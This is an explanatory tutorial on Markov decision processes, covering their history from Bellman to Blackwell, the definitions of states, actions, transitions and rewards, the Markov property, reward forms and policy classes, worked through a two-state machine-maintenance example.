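# Markov decision processes: states, actions, transitions, rewards, and why the policy is kept separate from the model

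## Decisions in sequence: the problem and where the formalism came from

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step, someone observes the current situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result is. The action also influences which situation comes next, usually with some element of chance. MDPs originated in the 1950s in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, inventories and schedules. Economists, ecologists and engineers now use them, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error.

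A factory manager with an ageing machine faces a problem of this kind. Running the machine while it is worn earns a little money today but leaves it worn tomorrow, while stopping for service costs money today but improves later output. The manager cannot judge an action by its immediate reward alone, because the action also affects the choices available next time. A machine in good order may, by chance, wear out this week or last for months. A fixed schedule, such as "service it on Thursday", therefore works badly, since the machine may still be in good order on Thursday. A rule such as "service it whenever it is worn" works in either case. Such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The MDP describes what each action would lead to and does not include a policy.

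### Chance, chains and returns

In the literature, the agent is the decision-maker, and the environment is everything that responds to its decisions. The mathematics is the same whether the agent is a person, a firm or a control program.

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to 1. When the outcomes are numbers, their expected value is their average, weighted by probability. If a repair costs 100 with probability 0.9 and 600 with probability 0.1, its expected cost is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 600 = 150. No single repair costs 150, but the average cost approaches 150 over many repairs.

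A Markov chain, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is a process that moves randomly from state to state, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose a dry day is followed by another dry day with probability 0.9 and by a wet one with probability 0.1, while after a wet day the two are equally likely. If today is dry, the probability that the day after tomorrow is dry is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, where the two terms cover a dry and a wet tomorrow. If today is wet, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Further ahead, both probabilities approach 5/6, so today's weather becomes less useful for prediction.

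A Markov chain can model a process that nobody controls, such as the weather. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds an agent that chooses an action in each state. Each state then has a separate set of transition probabilities for each available action, and each step brings a reward.

One sequence of states, actions and rewards, as it actually happened, is a trajectory. To compare trajectories one needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted. If r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on, the return is

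r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ (the Greek letter gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward one step away counts for 80 per cent of its face value, a reward two steps away for 64 per cent, and a reward ten steps away for about 11 per cent.

Discounting has an economic interpretation, since money in hand can earn interest. It also helps compare courses of action in a process that never stops. Without discounting, the total reward can be infinite, and comparing two infinite totals does not show which course of action was better. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 at every step forever has the finite return 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. Discounting can also represent the risk that the process ends. If the process stops for good with probability 0.2 after each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.8 to the power t, so the expected undiscounted total equals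 the discounted return of the process that never stops.

### From Bellman to Blackwell

Richard Bellman, then an associate professor of mathematics at Stanford, began working on decisions made in several stages in the summer of 1949, while consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) reprints the relevant passages of Bellman's autobiography. By his own account, Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide mathematical research from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The dates fit this account poorly, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had published a paper under the new name in 1952.

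Bellman set out the general theory in a September 1953 lecture, printed the following year as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954). In it, a set of numbers describes the state of a system, and each decision in a series transforms that state. One of his examples was replacing factory machinery. He first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions. Under that definition, the obvious way to find the best policy is to list every possible sequence, work out what each one yields and keep the best. The list quickly becomes unmanageable, because two possible actions at each of twenty steps make more than a million sequences.

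Bellman then asked how much information a decision-maker needs in order to act. He argued that the complete list of future decisions is far more than necessary, and that a prescription giving the decision at any stage "in terms of the current state of the system" is enough. Within two pages, he had changed the meaning of "policy" from a list of actions to a rule that maps a state to an action, which is the meaning still used today.

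The new definition also provides a method of calculation. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first one produced. We can therefore work backwards. With one step to go, we compare the actions in each state and record the best result. With two steps to go, we judge each action by the best result obtainable from the state it leads to, which we already know from the previous round. For a problem with two states, two actions and twenty steps, this takes forty comparisons of two actions each.

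The case for a rule is even stronger when outcomes are random. Each decision then determines only a probability distribution over next states, so a fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to the states that actually occur. A plan that listed a response to every possible history could do so, but it would be enormous, and Bellman judged enumeration "virtually impossible" here. He also pointed out that a decision-maker can no longer maximise the return itself, because the same policy may produce different returns on different occasions. He proposed judging a policy by its average, or expected, return instead, a convention that MDP theory has mostly kept.

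One of Bellman's examples has a rule as its solution. A prospector owns two gold mines and one delicate digging machine. Each time the prospector sends the machine to a mine, it either brings out a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks beyond repair and brings out nothing, with probabilities that differ between the mines. The best rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, given the gold that remains in each. As one mine empties, the same rule means switching to the other. In a passage of his autobiography that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman recalled his surprise that the answer came most easily as a decision, when he had been looking for an unknown function. He later described a solution in general as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy".

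The general theory in the 1954 paper differs from today's MDP in that it scores only the final state. An MDP gives a reward at every step, as in the earlier gold-mining example.

A month after Bellman's lecture, Shapley (1953) published *Stochastic Games*, which studied a two-player contest that moves between states. In each state both players choose a move, and the two moves together determine the payment and the probabilities for the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general account of a game that unfolds over time and with the proof that it has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the present state. Shapley's games also had a chance of stopping at every step, which has the same mathematical effect as a discount factor.

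The MDP is the one-player case of a stochastic game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (Hoffman and Karp, 1966) removed the condition that play must end, and noted that the game becomes a Markovian decision process when one player is a dummy, with no influence on events. In that sense, the theory of stochastic games included the one-player theory before it had a name.

The name came in a short RAND paper of April 1957. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the equation

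f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + Σ_j a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j) ].

Here f_N(i) is the best expected total reward over N steps from state i. The decision q brings an immediate reward b_i(q) and moves the system to state j with probability a_ij(q), and the sum over j averages the best total for the remaining N − 1 steps over the states that may come next. Bellman did not discount later rewards. He proved that as N increases, the best total grows in proportion to N, at a rate r per step that does not depend on the starting state. The proof assumes that every decision leaves some chance, above a fixed minimum, of moving from any state to any other. Bellman noted that weaker conditions would be enough, provided the states form one connected system.

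The equation arose from a problem about a machine that makes items one at a time. At each stage the machine may produce a perfect item, produce a defective one or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. It has k possible sources of failure. The operator can examine one of them, wait for a defective item to appear, repair only the immediate fault, or fit new parts without looking. The aim is to minimize the expected cost per item.

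For this problem, Bellman defined the state as k counters, each recording how many items the machine has made since the operator last examined one source of trouble. He left out the hidden condition of the parts because the operator cannot see it. The operator does know the counts, and the failure probabilities in the problem depend on them. A state need not be a physical condition of the equipment, but it must contain whatever bears on the result of each action.

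Ronald Howard wrote his 1958 doctoral thesis in electrical engineering at MIT on the subject, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming*, and followed it two years later with a book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. His best-known contribution is policy iteration, which starts from any policy, calculates the reward that policy yields, changes the action in each state where another action would do better, and repeats until no change helps. Bellman's 1954 paper had pointed in this direction by suggesting that it might be wiser to approximate the best policy directly than to approximate the best return.

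One of the book's problems, quoted on a University of Texas teaching page, is about a taxi driver who works in three towns. In towns A and C, the driver can cruise for passengers, queue at a cab stand or wait for a radio call. Town B has no radio service, so the driver has only the first two options there. The available actions can therefore depend on the state, as they do for the machine below.

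David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) opens with a formulation that a present-day reader would recognise (the paragraph is reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica). There are finite sets of states and actions. Once a day an observer notes the state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the immediate income and the probabilities for the next state. A unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ, where β is a discount factor. Blackwell set all this out before stating the problem, which is to choose the policy with the largest total expected income. He credited Howard with solving it. He called the case β = 1, in which later income counts in full, substantially more difficult, and approached it as the limit of cases with β below 1.

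The symbols have changed since, and two of the old ones are easy to misread. Bellman used q for a decision and i for a state, while Blackwell used q for a probability and i for an income.

| | Bellman, 1957 | Blackwell, 1962 | Notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | i | s | s |
| Action | q | a | a |
| Immediate reward | b_i(q) | i(s, a) | R(s, a) |
| Probability of the next state | a_ij(q) | q(s′ \| s, a) | T(s′ \| s, a) |
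| Discount factor | none | β | γ |

### A machine that wears out

Bellman's machine with its k counters is too large to work through by hand, so the worked example throughout is a smaller machine with two states and the same dilemma. The machine is either good or worn, and its operator can always see which. The operator can only run a good machine, but can either run a worn one as it is or send it in for service. The discount factor is γ = 0.8.

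| State | Action | Reward | Probability that it is good next | Probability that it is worn next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| worn | run | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| worn | service | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Service takes up one whole step, costs 2 and always works. A worn machine never recovers by itself.

Suppose the machine starts out good, runs and stays good, then runs again and wears out, earning a reward of 10 on each step. If the operator now services it and runs it once more, the next two rewards are −2 and 10, and the return over the four steps is 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.64 × (−2) + 0.512 × 10 = 21.84. If the operator runs the worn machine both times, the rewards are 2 and 2, and the return is 20.30. After only three steps, however, the return is lower with service (16.72) than without it (19.28), so an operator who looked one step ahead would never service the machine.

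These are returns of single trajectories, cut off after four steps. A policy has to face every trajectory that chance may produce. Because a good machine leaves nothing to choose, policies that look only at the present state can differ only in what they do with a worn one, and three of them will recur:

- "Keep running" never services the machine. A machine that starts out good pays 10 for four steps on average, wears out, and pays 2 at every step from then on.
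- "Service when worn" sends the machine in as soon as it is worn, so that it never runs in that state.
- "Coin flip" services a worn machine with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs it, with a fresh toss at every step at which the machine is worn. On average a worn machine runs once more before its service.

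## The four components: states, actions, transitions and rewards

The three policies treat a worn machine differently, but it responds to a run or a service the same way under all of them. An MDP describes that response with four components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. The tuple, or ordered list, (S, A, T, R) is the model of the environment.

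### Definitions and conditions

S must contain at least one state, and the process is in exactly one state at a time. For the machine, S = {good, worn}. A state can be a label, a number such as a stock level, or a list of numbers such as the lengths of several queues. S can also be infinite, as when the state is a temperature, and integrals then replace the sums below. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, say a state should contain all the relevant information available when the decision is made. By "relevant" they mean that the state and the chosen action together must determine the transition probabilities and the reward.

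A is the set of all actions, and A(s) is the subset available in state s. Each A(s) must contain at least one action, and the agent picks exactly one. Here A(good) = {run} and A(worn) = {run, service}.

Some authors also leave out actions that nobody should want. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait or recharge. They drop recharging from the action set when the battery is high, because it would always be foolish. This makes the problem smaller but puts a judgement about good behaviour into the model. A designer who later changed the rewards would have to remember to check that the judgement still held.

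Giving an action the same name in two states doesn't mean it has the same effect in both. A shared action set can give the false impression that it does, according to University of Alberta lecture notes on the theory of reinforcement learning. "Run" in a good machine and "run" in a worn one have separate rewards and transition probabilities, and the mathematics would be the same if the two actions had different names.

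T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The vertical bar means "given". For every state s and every action a in A(s), T must satisfy

T(s′|s,a) ≥ 0 for every s′, and Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) = 1.

Each available pair of state and action has its own probability distribution over next states. For unavailable pairs, T can be left undefined or set to zero for every next state, as in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). T describes only the net change over a step. If the machine jams and recovers between two inspections, T gives only the probability of what the operator finds at the second inspection. T also has no time index here, so the probabilities are the same on step 500 as on step 1.

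R(s,a) is a real number, the reward for taking action a in state s. A cost is a negative reward. Different kinds of consequences must be measured on a single scale. Puterman and Chan give the example of a fantasy game in which the player wins a sword, a shield and a potion, and has to put a number on each. The rewards must also be bounded, as they always are when S and A are finite. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, no discounted return is larger than R_max / (1 − γ), which is 50 for the machine.

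With one block of columns per action, the machine's transition function is:

| Present state | run → good | run → worn | service → good | service → worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.75 | 0.25 | unavailable | unavailable |
| worn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its reward function is:

| Present state | R(s, run) | R(s, service) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 10 | unavailable |
| worn | 2 | −2 |

There are three available pairs of state and action. Each has two transition probabilities, but the second follows from the first because they sum to 1, so three probabilities and three rewards describe the machine completely. A larger model, with 100 states and 10 actions in each, has 1,000 rewards and 99,000 probabilities to specify.

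### The Markov property

By giving T only the present state and action as inputs, the definition has already made an assumption. If s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, the assumption is

Pr(s_{t+1} = s′ | s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_t, a_t) = T(s′ | s_t, a_t).

A state has the Markov property if, for every possible past, the probability of the next state given everything that has happened so far equals its probability given only the current state and action. The same must hold for the reward, so once we know the current state and action, earlier events must not help to predict it.

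The Alberta notes also require the equation to hold for any way of choosing actions that relies only on the past. Suppose an operator could hear that a machine was about to wear out and stop it in time. The steps on which this operator ran the machine would show less wear than T predicts, although the machine had not changed.

The Markov property restricts only the environment's response, so the agent may use its memory to choose actions. Suppose an operator runs a worn machine exactly once more and then services it. If the machine was good on the previous step and is worn now, the operator runs it, and it is certain to be worn next. If it was already worn on the previous step, the operator services it, and it is certain to be good next. The current state alone is therefore not enough to predict the next state, and the sequence of states is not a Markov chain. The Markov property still holds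 because, given the action, T gives the right probability in both cases.

Under the coin-flip policy, by contrast, a worn machine has probability 1/2 of being good at the next step, whatever happened before, so the states do form a Markov chain. Both operators run a worn machine once on average before servicing it. Puterman and Chan note that "Markov" in "Markov decision process" refers to the rewards and transition probabilities, and that a process the model generates need not be a Markov chain.

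Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, uses "Markov decision process" more narrowly, for the trajectory produced by a policy that depends only on the present state, which makes the whole trajectory Markov. Ye also states that the policy does not affect the transition probabilities, so the difference from Puterman and Chan is in what the name covers.

### When the state leaves something out

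Sutton and Barto describe the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. If the past still helps predict the future once the current state is known, the usual remedy is to add the missing part of the past to the state.

A second version of the machine shows how this works. Suppose that each step is ten hours of running, and that the chance of wear depends on the hours since the last service:

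| Hours since service | Chance of wearing out during the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 20 or more | 0.4 |

A freshly serviced machine never wears out on its first step. It gets through the second with probability 0.8, and then lasts another 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 steps on average. Its expected life is therefore 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 steps, the same as the original machine's. An operator who recorded only "good" or "worn" would find that a good machine wears out on a quarter of its steps, and would fill in the same table as before.

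That table would give wrong predictions. Right after a service, the chance of wear is 0. If the machine was also good on the previous step, the chance is 1/3, because such a machine is at 10 hours a third of the time and at 20 or more hours the rest. The state and action are the same in both cases, but the probability depends on the earlier state, so the Markov property fails.

The figure of 0.25 also depends on when the operator services the machine. Suppose the operator could service good machines too, and did so whenever they reached 20 hours. The machine would then run two steps between services, with a 0.2 chance of wear over the two, and wear would appear in the log on a tenth of the running steps. If the state leaves out the hours, the supposed transition function describes both the machine and the operator's habits.

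Adding the hours to the state separates the two again. The good state splits into three:

| State and action | good, 0 h | good, 10 h | good, 20+ h | worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, 0 h: run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| good, 10 h: run | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| good, 20+ h: run | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| worn: run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| worn: service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is now correct whatever came before. The state does not need to distinguish 20 hours from 30, because the chance of wear no longer changes after 20. Other missing information can be added to the state in the same way. If machines wore out faster in winter, the state would include the season. If service took three steps, it would include the number of steps left.

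Adding states makes the model larger. The two-state machine needed 6 table entries for its transitions, and the four-state machine needs 20. If the chance of wear changed with every ten hours up to 1,000, there would be about a hundred good states. The number of states grows much faster when the state includes several quantities, because it must cover every combination of their values. A workshop that plans for ten of the four-state machines together has 4¹⁰ states, a little over a million. Bellman's machine with its k counters has the same difficulty, which the Alberta notes credit Bellman with naming the "curse of dimensionality". Even d quantities with only two possible values each give 2^d states. According to the notes, the only cure in the worst case is to change the problem.

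At its limit, this method makes the entire history the state. The Markov property then holds automatically, because the state includes all of the past. But such a state never occurs twice, so what the agent learns in one state never applies directly to a later one. A useful state has to leave out most of the past while keeping whatever changes the predictions.

### When the operator cannot see the state

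A model with the Markov property can still be of little direct use if the agent can't observe the state. David Poole and Alan Mackworth distinguish two cases in *Decision Processes*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. In a fully observable MDP, the agent sees the current state before it chooses an action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it sees only observations that depend on the state, and must choose based on past observations and actions.

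If the meter on the second machine broke, the operator could still recover the hours exactly by counting the steps since the last service. The state of the original two-state machine would be harder to work out if the machine were covered and the accounts arrived only at the end of the year. The accounts must be delayed because a reward of 10 or 2 would reveal the state. The operator must also be free to order a service at any time, since otherwise the list of available actions would reveal the state too.

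T is unchanged, and the Markov property still holds for the hidden state. But the operator can no longer follow the policy "service when worn". The operator does know that a serviced machine is good, and that each run multiplies the probability that it is still good by 0.75. That probability is 0.75 after one run, about 0.56 after two, and about 0.42 after three. The operator can still follow a rule such as "service after every third run", because it uses only what the operator knows.

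That probability can serve as a state, because the operator can work out its next value from the present value and the action, without the history. The new problem is fully observable, but its states are numbers between 0 and 1, so a table with two rows can no longer describe it. Puterman and Chan note that partially observable problems are a natural source of continuous state spaces.

### Four forms of the reward

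So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. Three other forms are common, and they differ in how much they can express.

The simplest form, R(s), makes the reward depend only on the current state. It does not fit the machine as defined, because the reward in the worn state is 2 or −2 depending on the action. The form still works if the state includes the last reward. The possible combinations are then (10, good), (10, worn), (2, worn) and (−2, good), plus a starting state with no previous reward. Each reward arrives one step late, which multiplies every return by 0.8 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the drawback is again a larger set of states.

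The form R(s,a,s′) also depends on the next state. Poole and Mackworth use it for a robot on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the robot hits the outer wall, it stays where it is and receives −1. The reward therefore depends on whether the old and new squares are the same, which can't be determined from either square alone.

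One can average over the next state to get back to the shorter form:

R(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′).

In an ordinary non-corner square beside the right-hand wall, this gives −0.1 for every action except "right", for which it gives −0.7, a reward the robot never receives.

Sutton and Barto start from the most detailed form, p(s′,r|s,a), the joint probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r. These probabilities add up to 1 over all combinations of s′ and r. The transition function follows by adding up over the rewards:

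T(s′|s,a) = Σ_r p(s′,r|s,a).

The expected reward follows by weighting each reward by its total probability:

R(s,a) = Σ_r r Σ_s′ p(s′,r|s,a).

For the expected reward given the next state, we restrict the average to the cases in which s′ occurs and divide by their total probability:

R(s,a,s′) = Σ_r r p(s′,r|s,a) / T(s′|s,a).

This last expression is meaningful only where T(s′|s,a) is above zero. If a transition cannot happen, there is no reward to average.

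These conversions work in one direction only. The following three machines all have the original transition function, and a good machine that runs earns 10 on average in each of them:

| Machine | Reward for running while good | Average if it stays good | Average if it wears out | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linked | 12 if it stays good, 4 if it wears out | 12 | 4 | 10 |
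| Lottery | 12 with probability 0.75, otherwise 4, regardless of wear | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the lottery machine, wear and reward are independent, so we multiply their probabilities. The machine stays good and earns 12 with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and stays good and earns 4 with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. These add up to T(good|good,run) = 0.75. The joint distribution is different for each of the three machines. The averages R(s,a,s′) are the same for the steady and lottery machines but different for the linked machine. R(s,a) is 10 for all three.

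Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the forms R(s,a) and R(s,a,s′) interchangeable. This is right for the expected return as long as T stays fixed, because each reward affects the expected return only through its average. Every policy that ignores past rewards has the same expected return on all three machines, though individual returns vary more on some than on others.

The choice of form matters outside those conditions. Suppose a better lubricant halves the chance of wear to 0.125. The linked machine now earns 0.875 × 12 + 0.125 × 4 = 11 on average, while the other two still earn 10. A designer who had written down R(s,a,s′) would only have to change T. A designer who had kept only R(s,a) = 10 would also have to change the reward, but could not calculate its new value from 10, which is an average under the old T. Losing the link between reward and next state also matters under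 partial observability. An operator who cannot see the linked machine can infer from a reward of 4 that it has just worn out, but would learn nothing about wear from the same reward on the lottery machine.

### Why definitions differ

Poole and Mackworth define an MDP by the four components above. Many recent authors use a shorter or longer list, usually because they are answering a different question.

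The shortest definition of an MDP, in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), includes only states, actions and transitions, and leaves out the reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* adds a start distribution, which gives the probability of each possible first state, and introduces rewards later as an extension. Its definitions draw partly on formal verification, the mathematical checking of whether a system can behave wrongly. Many questions in that field need no reward. For example, the probability that a good machine wears out within five steps is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76, regardless of what the machine earns.

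A start distribution is needed to give a policy a single value rather than one for each starting state. *A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which connects MDPs with a logic for reasoning about events, includes one, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not. The survey explains that in a finite discounted MDP, at least one policy is best from every starting state, so one can look for it without knowing where the process starts.

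The horizon is the number of steps. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation. It uses a finite horizon without a discount factor, since a finite sum of rewards doesn't need one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both a finite horizon and a discount factor, and adds a start distribution over the questions a language model has to answer.

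Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, also include the set of all policies the agent may choose from as the last of seven entries in their definition. They do not include any particular policy. Because they let the reward depend on time, they do not need a separate entry for the discount factor γ. They write the reward at step t as γᵗ times a fixed reward function.

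| Work | Reward | Start distribution | Horizon | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Responsible AI* | none | optional | no | no |
| *A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* | R(s,a,s′) | yes | no | no |
| *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* | R(s,a) | yes | yes | yes |
| *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* | added later | yes | no | no |
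| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | R(s,a) | no | no | yes |
| *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* | R(s,a) | yes | yes | no |
| Ding | R(s,a,s′) | no | no | yes |
| Guo and Laurière | R(s,a), varying with time | yes | yes | inside the reward |

### Decision process and decision problem

The horizon and the discount factor can change which action is best, even when S, A, T and R stay the same. With one step left, running a worn machine earns 2 and servicing it earns −2, so the operator should run it. With two steps left and γ = 0.8, running it twice returns 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, while servicing it and then running it returns −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6, so the operator should service it. If γ is 0.4 instead, the two returns are 2.8 and 2, and running is better again.

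Puterman and Chan distinguish a Markov decision process from a Markov decision problem. Their decision process has five components: states, actions, transitions, rewards and the planning horizon. A decision problem is a decision process together with a criterion for comparing policies. They discuss three criteria: the expected total reward, the expected discounted total reward, and the long-run average reward per step. The discount factor is therefore part of the criterion. They acknowledge that most of the literature uses "Markov decision process" for both, and they do the same in the rest of the book.

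Guo and Laurière similarly separate the process from the objective, defining the Markov decision problem as maximising the expected total reward over the allowed policies. Van Roy (2025), describing a Stanford course in *Markov Decision Processes*, also lists decision processes and decision objectives as separate things for students to formulate. The Alberta notes instead count the objective as one of the elements of an MDP, though they state that the discounted objective may not faithfully capture a given decision problem and that other objectives are possible.

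Keeping the criterion separate makes it easy to evaluate policies in different ways with the same model. Under the long-run average, "keep running" earns 2 per step. "Service when worn" earns 10 per step for an average of four steps and then pays 2 for a service, or 38 / 5 = 7.6 per step overall. The long-run average is unaffected by rewards in any finite period. Poole and Mackworth point out that if every later step pays 1, the average is the same whether the first payment is 1,000,000 or 0. An operator who might have to close the factory next year would want a different criterion, and could change it without measuring the machine again.

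Which entries count as extra is partly a matter of convention, because we can move several of them into S and T. For a horizon of twenty steps, we can add the number of steps left to the state, which turns the machine's two states into forty. For a start distribution, we can add an initial state with a single action that leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities. A discount factor of 0.8 has the same effect as a 0.2 chance of stopping after each step, so we can replace it with a state "ended", which gives no reward and which the process never leaves. A good machine that runs is then good next with probability 0.6, worn with probability 0.2 and ended with probability 0.2.

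## Policies, and the process each one produces

The model gives the consequences of running or servicing a worn machine, but not which one the operator chooses. A policy π specifies how that choice is made. In its simplest form, it is a table of numbers π(a|s), each the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. For every state, these numbers must be nonnegative and add up to 1 over the available actions A(s). Running is the only action available for a good machine, so π(run|good) = 1 under every policy. Each of the three policies is therefore determined by the probability of servicing a worn machine, which is 0 for "keep running", 1 for "service when worn" and 1/2 for "coin flip".

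### Classes of policy

A more elaborate policy can use the past. The history at step t is everything up to the present state, h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_t), and a policy that uses it assigns probabilities π(a|h_t). Puterman and Chan sort policies along two independent lines: the information the agent uses, which is either the present state or the history, and the mechanism by which it chooses, which is either deterministic or random. The machine has a policy of each kind:

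| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the present state | Service when worn | Coin flip |
| Uses the history | Run a worn machine exactly once more, then service it | Toss a coin the first time the machine is worn, and do the same with it ever after |

The simpler kinds are special cases of the more general ones. A deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that gives one action probability 1, and a policy based on the present state is a history-based policy that ignores the rest of the history. Even with a full history, the agent can only choose from A(s_t). Puterman and Chan leave past rewards out of the history because the states and actions determine them. That is true of the original machine, but the lottery machine's reward varies by chance, so its operator would have to record the rewards as well.

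A policy can also change over time. Puterman and Chan build a policy from decision rules, one for each step, and the rules can differ. The operator who should service a worn machine with two steps left, but run it with one step left, needs a policy whose rule changes between those steps. That policy depends only on the present state and the step number, but it is not stationary. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step and depends only on the present state, as the three policies for the machine do.

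The classes differ greatly in size. Suppose the machine starts out good and the operator makes ten decisions. There are two deterministic stationary policies. If the operator may also use the step number, there are 512, because the machine can be worn at any of the last nine decisions. If the operator may use the whole history, a policy needs a separate entry for each of the 511 histories that end with a worn machine, so there are 2^511 deterministic policies, a number with 154 digits. Puterman and Chan point out that the storage such policies require grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody could write most of them down. Puterman and Chan need the large class mainly to define "best". In a finite discounted MDP, some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy.

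### The probability of a trajectory

To get from a policy to a process, we also need to know where the process starts. Let μ(s_0) be the probability that the first state is s_0. The agent then chooses an action, the environment responds with a new state, and so on in alternation. Multiplying the probabilities in the order in which the events happen gives

Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, …) = μ(s_0) π(a_0|h_0) T(s_1|s_0,a_0) π(a_1|h_1) T(s_2|s_1,a_1) …

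Each factor comes from either the agent or the environment, so we can collect them into two groups:

Pr(trajectory) = [ μ(s_0) × Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ] × [ Π_t π(a_t|h_t) ].

The capital Π stands for a product over all steps. The first bracket contains the environment's start distribution and transition probabilities. The second contains the agent's choices, and only there can the earlier history appear. When rewards are random, the joint probability p(s′,r|s,a) replaces T, and the two brackets stay separate.

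Take a machine that starts out good, runs and stays good, then runs again and wears out. The environment contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The operator now makes two more decisions. If the operator services the machine, it is certain to be good next, and if the operator runs it, it is certain to stay worn, so the next transition contributes a factor of 1 either way. The policy alone decides how the 0.1875 divides among the possible continuations:

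| Policy | Service, then run | Run, then run | Run, then service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Service when worn | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.09375 | 0.046875 | 0.046875 |
| One toss, kept for good | 0.09375 | 0.09375 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.1875, because no policy can affect how a good machine wears.

An infinite trajectory usually has probability zero, because its probability is a product of infinitely many factors. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, therefore assign a probability to each finite beginning, which is the total probability of all infinite trajectories that start that way. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture on planning in MDPs, cites the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem from probability theory to show that, for any finite model, start distribution and policy, there is exactly one probability distribution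 over trajectories whose start, choices and transitions have the required probabilities.

However, two different policies can produce the same process. Suppose one operator always services a worn machine, and another does the same but would give up servicing for good if anyone ever ran the machine worn. Their policies differ only after someone runs a worn machine, which never happens under either policy, so no amount of watching the machine would tell the operators apart. Main and Randour prove that two policies yield the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, exactly when they agree on every history that can occur under them.

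### From a policy to a Markov chain

A stationary policy makes the process much simpler. Under "coin flip", a worn machine can be good at the next step in only one way: the operator services it, with probability 1/2, and the service works, with probability 1. The other action, running it, also has probability 1/2 but leads to a good machine with probability 0. The total is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. In general, we weight the transition probability of each action by the probability that the agent takes it:

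P^π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s′|s,a).

The same weighting gives the expected reward in each state:

r^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) R(s,a).

For "coin flip" in the worn state, this is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0.

The numbers P^π(s′|s) add up to 1 over s′, since they are an average of distributions that each do. They also describe a Markov chain, because neither π nor T depends on anything before the present state. The actions have dropped out, and what remains is a chain with an expected reward attached to each state, known as a Markov reward process. The three policies turn the one model into three of them:

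| Policy | r^π(good) | r^π(worn) | P^π(worn\|good) | P^π(good\|worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Service when worn | 10 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

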